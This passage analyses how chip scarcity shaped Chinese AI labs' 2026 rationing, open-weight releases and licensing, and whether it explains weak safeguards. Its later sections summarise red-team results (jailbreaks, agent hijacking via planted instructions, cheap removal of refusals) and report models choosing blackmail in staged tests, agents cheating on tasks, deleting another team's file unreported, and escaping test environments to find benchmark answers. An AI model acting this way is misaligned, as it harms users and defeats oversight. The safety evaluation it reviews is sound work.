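| April | Flat-fee coding | Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic package |
| July | New consumer subscriptions | Moonshot paused sales |
| August | Paid API | DeepSeek raised prices |
| November | Free chat and long conversations | DeepSeek set daily quotas and shorter inputs |

The coding cases fit well, and so does Doubao, where ByteDance turned off the feature, part of a free service, to save chips and prevent failures. Over the same holiday, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in its own departments to free compute for its models.

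DeepSeek is an exception to the rule that free users face cuts first. It raised prices for paying customers three months before it set the new quotas on free ones. It may have moved free users to smaller or slower models earlier, which outsiders might not have seen. It may also value free users highly because the app made it famous, but that kind of explanation could fit any order of cuts.

Moonshot is a partial exception. New subscribers would have paid the same fee as existing ones for the same service, so value per chip-hour gives no reason to serve one group and refuse the other. But Moonshot had already made a promise to its existing subscribers. Some paying customers also lost service though no one had decided to cut them off. In April, Caixin described API services at MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu as overloaded or suspended.

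Comparing labs is a weak test because they have different chips and customers. DeepSeek's own sequence is stronger evidence, and it is the one that contradicts the rule.

Ordinary free chat probably survived because it uses little compute. If 90 percent of the tokens in V4.1-Flash's week on OpenRouter were cached, the remaining 5.9 trillion would equal about three billion chat exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, or nearly nine a week for each of Doubao's 345 million monthly users. Cutting off people who ask a few questions a day would free few chips and lose a large audience. Limiting heavy users saves much more compute, and DeepSeek's limits fall mainly on them.

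Charging free users can also draw complaints. After ByteDance introduced paid tiers for Doubao in May, at 68 to 500 yuan a month (about $10 to $74), the complaint that Doubao was stupid and now charged money trended on Chinese social media.

It is harder to tell how much labs ration video generation. Each request takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI closed Sora partly for that reason, but the cuts reported at Chinese labs mostly concern chat and coding. Longer queues for video would also be easy to miss, because users already expect to wait for a clip and a lab can lengthen the wait without announcing it.

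## Open weights, closed flagships and who pays for serving

A lab that can't serve everyone who wants its model can publish the weights, which lets any cloud company with enough chips run the model and sell access to it. The lab's own chips then no longer limit how many people can use the model. The lab pays for training, while the host pays for serving and recovers the money from its customers.

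### How Kimi K3 reached other companies' chips

For its first eleven days, from 16 to 27 July 2026, Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose serving software many hosts use, announced on 22 July that partners approved by Moonshot were already testing K3 on their machines. K3's main attention method doesn't work with the usual way of reusing a cached prompt, so Moonshot wrote the code that handles this in vLLM.

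K3's weights, published on 27 July, take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. Other hosts were selling K3 the same day. Two days later Together AI (2026), an American host, announced a partnership to offer every future open Kimi model on servers in the United States from launch day. TechNode (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud customers could also buy K3 by 30 July, though the host Fireworks runs the model. Microsoft warns buyers in its catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, that their data will leave its systems.

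Vercel is an American company that passes developers' requests to many models. In early December, its catalogue page for Kimi K3 listed sixteen companies that serve the model, fourteen of them based outside China. The page also gives typical speeds on Vercel's own traffic. The two Chinese hosts, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud, generated 49 and 59 tokens a second for each user. The twelve foreign hosts with a measured speed had a median of about 144, and the fastest reached 363. A host can increase its speed by putting fewer users on each chip, so these figures don't show how many people each company serves. But the two Chinese hosts are near the bottom, as one would expect if they have older or more crowded chips.

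American hosts can buy the Blackwell chips that Moonshot can't. In November Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, days after Washington announced its rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That sum would have rented about 4,200 chips for a year at April's price. The rule doesn't stop an American company from running K3 on Blackwells in the United States and selling its output.

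Publishing weights moves demand onto other companies' hardware without increasing the world's supply of chips. A K3 agent on an American host competes for the same scarce Blackwells as other agents. The relief is also greatest outside China, because hosts inside China face the same export controls as Moonshot. Those hosts gained another option with Moonshot's next flagship, K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for it on two of its Ascend-based systems.

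### What a hosted customer is worth

Until K3, Moonshot earned little when other companies served its models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recounts that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required large businesses to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, any company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Companies can still use K3 internally without paying.

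According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, Moonshot was asking the three American cloud companies in August for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage and had not settled how to audit token use. Some smaller hosts had already signed. Amazon's Bedrock service appears in Vercel's December list, which suggests that Amazon and Moonshot have since reached some agreement.

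Whether a 30 percent share is a good deal for Moonshot depends on what else its chips could be doing. Suppose K3 earns R dollars per chip-hour on Moonshot's own service, and an hour of chip time is worth λ in its best other use. For each dollar that a customer spends, Moonshot gains

1 − λ/R if it serves the customer itself

s if a host serves the customer and passes on a share s

The host is the better choice when λ > (1 − s) × R, where λ is what a chip-hour is worth elsewhere, s is the developer's revenue share and R is the revenue per chip-hour. If K3 earns $10 per chip-hour and the share is 30 percent, Moonshot should prefer the host once its chips are worth more than $7 an hour elsewhere. A lab that can rent more chips at $4 an hour would rather serve the customer itself and keep all the revenue. With no revenue share, as under the older licences, the developer gains only from customers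 it would have turned away or never reached. The calculation assumes the customer spends the same amount in both places and ignores the wider benefits of having more users.

Those benefits are large for a company that few people had heard of. Some customers would never send their data to a Chinese company. Airbnb, which Congress has questioned about its use of Chinese models, told Fortune that it used only a few, all open and all through approved American providers. Gordon (2026) also reports in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Chinese models handled 57 percent of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter in one week in July. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so the share across all American companies is surely much lower.

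Other companies also build on an open model, which helps to make it a standard. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent on Kimi (Fortune, 2026). Developers who adapt a model sometimes improve it. A 2026 study by Wang Jin and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined 1,981 Chinese and American open models on a public leaderboard and found that 1,792 were community adaptations. The best of these repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on the leaderboard's tests. Their advantage was greatest among small models, so it probably matters less for a model the size of K3.

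Openness can also help with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in the 2024 interview with 36Kr that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that publishing that work makes a company more attractive to them.

Demand for Moonshot's own API stayed strong after the company released K2.5 with open weights in January. Capacity quickly became tight, and some business clients offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments to get priority (CnTechPost, *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, 2026). Those clients could have gone to another host, such as Microsoft, which was offering K2.5 by 6 February (Savage, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

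In return for this reach, the developer gives up most of the revenue from hosted use and much of its control. Hosts see the customers' conversations, and Moonshot's access to data was another open question in its talks with the cloud companies. A host may also compress the model or run it badly, and customers will blame Kimi, so Moonshot runs a programme that checks whether hosts reproduce its models' behaviour. The downloaded weights don't include any filters or monitoring that Moonshot runs on its own service, and Moonshot can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

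The new licence adds a legal risk. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, argues that downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of information, so courts might not let the government ban their use. A revenue-sharing contract is much more clearly a transaction with a Chinese company, which the government has established powers to block. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American hosts might then have to stop paying Moonshot, and the K3 licence doesn't allow large hosts to keep serving the model without an agreement.

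### Closed flagships and delayed weights

Alibaba keeps the weights of its strongest models private. It launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported, and it had earlier offered the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. This strategy suits a company that already sells computing power, because customers who want the best Qwen model have to use Alibaba Cloud, where they may also buy storage, databases and other services.

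Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, but it published more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. In August it was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large users of a newer open model, according to Reuters' sources. It has also invested in Moonshot and sells K3, Moonshot's open flagship, on its own cloud. Alibaba therefore earns money from serving a competitor's flagship, while no competitor can serve Qwen4-Max. But Qwen4-Max can reach only as many people as Alibaba's chips can serve, and Alibaba Cloud was already limiting sales of its coding plans in April.

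Moonshot has settled on something between the two, in which it sells a new model alone for a short time and then publishes it.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Who could serve it at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | same day | Moonshot and other hosts |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | Moonshot |
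| Qwen4-Max | mid-November 2026 | not published | Alibaba |

Cloudflare offered K2.6 on the day it came out (*Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI*, 2026), so the eleven-day delay for K3 is a recent choice. K3 was Moonshot's flagship for 99 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it, so Moonshot was its only provider for a ninth of that time, including the days of greatest publicity.

Software preparation can explain some of K3's delay, because the design was new and hosts would have served it poorly without the code that Moonshot and vLLM were writing. It explains much less of the delay for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, since hosts had already been running K3 for three months. Moonshot also seems to have chosen the date for commercial reasons, since it promised in advance that the weights would follow by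 4 November. The model was good enough to be worth selling exclusively. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on launch day that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for K3.

### Why a lab opens or closes a model

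Moonshot's timing in July suggests that easing its compute shortage wasn't its main reason for publishing K3's weights. It paused new subscriptions three days after launching K3 but held the weights back for another eight days. A lab that mainly wanted to shed load would have published as soon as hosts could run the model. Compute scarcity is still an obvious reason to publish weights because, by the calculation above, a lab with scarcer chips loses less by letting a host have the customer. Interconnected wrote that Moonshot "almost surely needs other providers to meet demand".

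Other labs' choices also show that scarcity doesn't determine whether a lab releases its weights. Alibaba is a constrained lab too, but it closed its flagship. Anthropic ran out of compute in the spring and released no weights. Meta released the weights of its first Llama model in 2023 although it could buy any chip on the market.

Chinese state policy favoured openness before the American chip controls existed, so Beijing's support for it can't be only a reaction to them, though later policy may well be. Jin and colleagues trace this support through planning documents. The "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan adopted in 2021 made open source part of the national digital strategy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for open-source development in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. This support makes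 openness respectable and probably easier to fund, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a model, as Qwen4-Max shows.

Commercial strategy explains more of the differences between labs. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. Moonshot needed to become known and had no cloud business to protect. After K3 made it famous, it began asking hosts for money. Alibaba already had customers and a cloud. Gordon reports that Chinese companies accept thin margins to gain market share and make their models a standard. "Strategy" can be stretched to cover whatever a company does, which weakens this explanation, but here at least it fits both the decision to open and the decision to close.

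Of the possible motives for these decisions, safety has the least evidence behind it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. That is evidence that safety affected what the company published, but it did not stop the release. Interconnected attributes Alibaba's closed models to revenue and the company's wish to get users accustomed to its platform, not to any danger in releasing them.

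### Did containment push China towards openness?

Jin and colleagues tried to measure whether American restrictions made open AI more attractive in China. They combined six kinds of data: Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, research papers from the preprint server arXiv, the companies the papers' authors worked for, and the full text of American patents.

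Their main test counts forks. A fork is a copy of a software project that a developer makes in their own GitHub account, usually to use or change it. The researchers picked four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, the tightening of 17 October 2023 and a further revision on 2 December 2024. For each event they compared the weekly number of forks per project in the surrounding five weeks with the number in the week just before it:

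change = (average forks per project in week t) − (average forks per project in the week before the event)

Across the four events, language-model projects gained 143 extra forks a week per thousand projects in the series the researchers associate with China, and 12 in the series they associate with the United States. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted chips. To allow for changes in general activity on GitHub, the researchers also repeated the comparison for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted the result.

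The weakest part of the method is how it identifies Chinese developers. The researchers' records did not include each developer's country, so they counted forks from the first 18 hours of the day (through hour 17) as Chinese and forks from the last six as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the researchers kept it, their Chinese day runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, which is sensible, but it also includes the whole European working day and, in October, the morning and early afternoon in New York until 2 p.m. Since the study measures the rise in the number of forks and not the percentage rise, the same proportional rise everywhere would look bigger in the Chinese series if that series started with more forks.

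The timing of the events also complicates the results. The week before 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, so any return to work would look like a response to the controls. Subtracting the other projects should remove most of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that step. The last event came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released V3, which gave developers everywhere a reason to look at Chinese models. The averages exclude the most extreme one percent of projects, which keeps a single popular project from dominating them but doesn't remove the effect of a general surge of interest.

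Even a perfectly measured rise would be weak evidence of why labs publish their weights. Forks show that developers wanted open software, and many of the projects they copied were American. A developer in Shanghai might turn to open models because of chip controls, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to China, or because open models had recently become good. All three factors changed over the same two and a half years and affected every Chinese developer, so there is no unaffected Chinese group to compare with. In the study, containment is only "associated with" a more open ecosystem.

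The researchers also found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms in six areas, such as model compression, efficient inference and running models on phones. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and compared the gap with that in the third quarter of 2022, the last before the first chip controls. The gap widened in China's favour in areas including compression and efficient inference, which fits what DeepSeek was doing in the same years. But the measure compares counts rather than shares, and China's output of AI papers grew quickly in every area. It also counts each author separately, so a paper with ten Chinese authors adds ten.

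The evidence on how Chinese models spread is stronger, because it depends less on timing. American and Chinese researchers mentioned Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers at broadly similar rates, and company researchers showed only a modest preference for models from their own country. On GitHub, developers in both countries adopted the major open models at about the same speed just after release, but adoption levelled off sooner among Americans. The GitHub finding relies on the same method of guessing developers' country from the hour of the day.

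American patents are the exception. They often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons, and that the patents therefore understate how much American business uses them. That is plausible, given how carefully Airbnb described its own use to Fortune. Publication delay is probably also part of the explanation. American patent applications normally become public eighteen months after filing, so one for an invention that used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would not usually have appeared before the middle of 2026. ChatGPT and Llama came out about two years before R1.

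## What scarcity does to safety tuning and safeguards

Chinese models tend to do worse than the best American ones when testers try to get dangerous help out of them. The chip shortage is an obvious possible cause, since a lab that turns away paying customers may have little compute left for safety work. The shortage could also limit misuse, because quotas restrict criminals as much as other users.

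Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation, while service-level safeguards are filters and monitoring that a provider runs around the model. Testers try to defeat both with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. They also try to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the emails or documents that an agent reads.

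### What the testers found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most resistant of the DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules, and the commerce secretary responded to the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". But testers outside the government later found similar weaknesses.

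FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three jailbreaks got harmful answers 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject. Preparing an attack took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding. Someone had already posted one of the jailbreaks on social media for the previous model, V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

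Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried them plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

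The testers also gave GLM-5.2 a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted hijacking attacks in them. None of the 31 public attacks they tried worked. When a program searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

It did worse in biology, where it answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. It also never refused when testers asked it to write working attacks on ten browser flaws, with up to 300 messages for each. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request doesn't sound malicious. Security teams do the same work to check their own software, so a lab that trained its model to refuse all such requests would lose legitimate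 customers.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 tried both to write attacks and to break into a simulated company network. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a browser-flaw test that gives credit for partial progress, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The lack of refusals mattered less in July than it might have, because K3 was not yet very good at these attacks.

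These comparisons are not quite fair to the Chinese labs. In CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their filters on, as customers get them, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ran from the weights alone, without filters. Some of the gap therefore comes from the filters rather than from how well each lab tuned its model. FAR.AI's test doesn't have this problem because it used DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could have added filters.

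### Copied skills and missing refusals

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build, but it reports no test of this. The claim is plausible because the transcripts Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of collecting are mostly coding and agent work, which Claude seldom has reason to refuse. A model trained on them learns the skills but sees hardly any refusals.

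But a developer can teach refusals separately, and the Chinese labs have done so. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3's published weights on an American host that ran no filter. The model refused 86.5 percent of unsafe requests and only 4 percent of harmless ones worded to look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

The audit also ran a standard set of harmful prompts, scored from 0 (no useful help) to 1. K3 scored 0.048 and V4-Pro 0.032, both better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.203. If copying removed refusals, K3 should have done much worse than V4-Pro, because Moonshot had copied far more than DeepSeek by Anthropic's February count.

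V4-Pro's good score also shows that passing a fixed set of prompts proves little, because FAR.AI's testers got past the same model's refusals almost every time. Standard sets are public, so labs can train on them. To resist a persistent attacker, a model needs training examples of attacks, which copied coding transcripts don't contain. A lab that writes all its own training data also lacks these examples until it seeks them out, so distillation may explain a little of the weakness but probably not much.

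### What safety tuning costs

Safety tuning uses the same chips as the rest of post-training, the stages after a model's first long pass through text. Labs rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, but the speeds measured for V4-Pro on H20s allow a rough estimate. Suppose DeepSeek trained one more specialist model, this one for resisting attacks, with 32 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, the same amount estimated earlier for each of the others. Generating the model's attempts would take about 13,000 chip-hours, and updating the model would take perhaps 25,000 more. A cluster of 2,000 H20s would finish in about 19 hours.

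One round is not enough, because testers find new jailbreaks and the lab has to train again. Ten rounds would occupy the same cluster for eight days and cost about $760,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A lab short of chips would notice this, since each round delays an experiment that might improve the model's coding. The total is still small next to the rest of post-training, and most harmful requests need far fewer than the 20,000 tokens per attempt that the estimate assumes.

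Compute scarcity does not easily explain how DeepSeek handled the V3.2 jailbreak. The prompt was already circulating on social media, and adding it to the training examples or blocking it on the API would have taken almost no chip time. DeepSeek may have considered it pointless to block one prompt when attackers can reword it, but this prompt worked every time, and anyone with API access could have copied it.

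Moonshot AI says it found the compute for K3.1 Pro's extra reinforcement learning during the shortage and spread it over hundreds of kinds of task. The company decided how much of that compute went to training the model to resist attacks.

Skilled people may be harder to find than chips. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it has tested to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. That work needs specialists who invent attacks full-time, and a lab can't rent them by the hour as it can chips.

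### The hacking data Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro got steadily better at writing working attacks during training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

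Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. The model gets the source code and a compiled copy of a program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, it has to run code of its choosing on the target within three attempts. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent.

| Model | Score (percent) | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
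| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5 | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |

The last column is inferred from the four scores, which are all multiples of 1/21 and could not come from a test with fewer than 21 tasks. The test may have 42 or 63 tasks, but if it has 21, the removal changed the score by two tasks, which could easily be luck. Either way, the released model solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the skill comes largely from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

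*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own numbers, removing the hacking data narrowly met that aim. K3.1 Pro would have been ahead of V4.1-Flash with the data, but the released model is slightly behind it. Moonshot also says that the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that nobody reviews.

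Leaving data out of training takes no extra chips and may save some, so compute scarcity was no obstacle here. The comparison needed a second trained version of a very large model, though Moonshot may already have had one from normal development. Leaving the data out is also easier to defend commercially than having the model refuse requests, since customers who want help with ordinary code lose little. Anyone with the weights could presumably train some of the missing skill back in.

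### Filters on every request

Safety tuning mostly uses compute once, but a filter uses it on every request. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers for blocking jailbreaks, small models that read each prompt and answer, added 23.7 percent to the compute needed for serving. With that overhead, a lab whose chips were already full would serve 19 percent fewer requests. About a year later, Anthropic described a redesign that cut the overhead to about 1 percent.

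So a constrained lab had a good reason to skip such filters in 2025 and a much weaker one in 2026. Running them may take somewhat more compute for such a lab than for Anthropic. A filter reads far more than it writes, so most of its work is prefill, the stage where H20s are slow. When it monitors an agent, it also has to reread a long history at every call or keep its own cache in scarce memory.

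Moonshot runs a filter in spite of the shortage, and Agarwal's audit compared K3 as Moonshot serves it with the unfiltered weights.

| K3 | With Moonshot's filter, reasoning on | Weights only, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests that look dangerous | 70% | 4% |
| Chose blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22 to 26% |

The filter caught more unsafe requests but also blocked most of the harmless ones. The audit found the same fault in a service with far better chips, where a filter on Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 757 of 1,273 biology questions, so the need to save compute may not fully explain it.

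The blackmail figures come from scenarios in which the model, acting as an agent, can threaten someone to reach its goal. V4-Pro did so in 98 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 13 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Agarwal warns against reading much into any single number. The two columns differ in reasoning as well as filtering, and K3 wrote that it was probably in a test in 91 percent of the unfiltered blackmail runs. One person did the whole audit, but the logs are public.

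### After the weights are out

A filter works only when people use the model through the provider's service. According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, users who run a model themselves can also remove its trained refusals, so tests of the original weights show only the minimum an attacker could get. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis that estimated the cost of removing refusals from GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, at about $1,200. Eight days on a 2,000-chip cluster would have cost Zhipu several hundred times as much.

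Against an attacker who downloads the model, then, it hardly matters whether a chip shortage led the lab to do less safety tuning, and the decision to publish the weights matters much more. GLM-5.3 wrote complete attacks on browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release as too dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, then published them.

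Scarcity contributes indirectly by making a lab more willing to publish its models, though other motives explain most such decisions. The harm also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and called the hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

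Hosts can add their own filters, although the one in Agarwal's audit did not. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall argues that the popularity of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls. American policy has relied on such safeguards, which work only while the developer is the one serving the model.

### Quotas as a brake on misuse

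Rationing could reduce harm by limiting how much anyone can do with a model, since an attack can take a lot of compute. In the test on the simulated company network, UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

An attempt that used its full allowance would be about 78 times the size of the 20-request agent task priced earlier. On Moonshot's old $19 plan, one attempt would have taken more than a month's quota and ten attempts more than a year's, so a quota like this would make the flat-fee plan useless for the attack. The API has no such quota, and the same attempt would cost about $70 there at K3's launch prices, or roughly $700 for ten attempts and one success. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

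Now that the weights are public, an attacker can also rent the hardware to run K3. The model fits on an eight-B300 server, which rented for about $33 an hour in April.

Quotas do even less against a request that takes only one answer. Instructions for making a weapon run to a few thousand tokens, well under a free app's daily limit. A quota would slow someone searching for a new jailbreak, because automated searches send thousands of prompts. But attackers can open more accounts, and the resellers that Anthropic described replaced each account it banned.

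DeepSeek's November limits, then, probably prevent a little casual misuse and almost no organised misuse. Labs didn't introduce such limits for safety.

### Weak safeguards at labs with plenty of chips

Safeguards vary widely among American labs with plenty of chips, which suggests that scarcity is not the main cause of weak ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of FAR.AI running the same attacks against four leading closed models and calculating how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all subjects and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost more than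 $14,000.

This is the closest match to the V4-Pro test, because the same organisation measured the same trait. Google, one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, still did far worse than Anthropic, which was rationing its customers' access that spring. FAR.AI concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", since other companies already defend against every attack that worked.

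A broader comparison from late 2025 shows the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists one model's score per company on a Stanford test of whether models refuse requests that government rules or company policies prohibit. A perfect score is 1.

| Company | Model | Score | Free to buy the best chips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.93 | yes |
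| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | no |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | no |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.48 | no |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 0.40 | yes |

The three Chinese companies average 0.61 and the five American ones 0.74, but most of that gap comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which put unusual effort into safety. Without them, the American average falls to 0.62, so the gap may not be an effect of scarcity. The averages are only suggestive because they cover eight companies with one model each, and R1 was older than most of the other models.

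Scarcity also doesn't explain the differences among Chinese labs well. Zhipu, which is on the American Entity List, faces chip limits at least as tight as DeepSeek's, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. The timing doesn't fit well either. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did badly before agents caused the rush for compute, while GLM-5.2 did better after Chinese labs had been rationing for months.

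Evidence on reward hacking, a different trait, supports the same conclusion. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

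The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent, followed by Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent. Open models from Zhipu and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most, but so was one from Nvidia, which makes the chips other labs are short of, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8 percent of runs, so results also vary a lot within one company.

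These scores don't measure how well Chinese models resist jailbreaks, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still fake its test results. They do show that plenty of compute doesn't produce well-behaved agents. Agents from labs with plenty of compute also escape their tests. K3 escaped its test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and OpenAI's agents had done much the same in July, breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in the process.

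None of this rules out an effect of scarcity. More compute might have allowed DeepSeek to do more rounds of safety tuning, and nobody has compared the same lab with and without enough chips. But the estimated costs are modest, and constrained and well-supplied labs overlap on nearly every test. Scarcity probably has less effect than differences in how much each company cares about safety.

### What customers and regulators ask for

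Labs tend to fix the faults they are penalized for. Zhipu sells coding agents, and a hijacked agent harms the customer who bought it, while any harm from answering a sensitive biology question falls on people who are not Zhipu's customers. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well but had weak safeguards on biology, as one would expect if customers set the priorities.

Chinese regulators have cared most about politics. Rules in force since 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values", and labs tune their models accordingly. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Communist Party's talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Some of that gap may come from the model's Chinese training text. But if Anthropic is right that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers, at least one constrained lab spent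 effort on political tuning.

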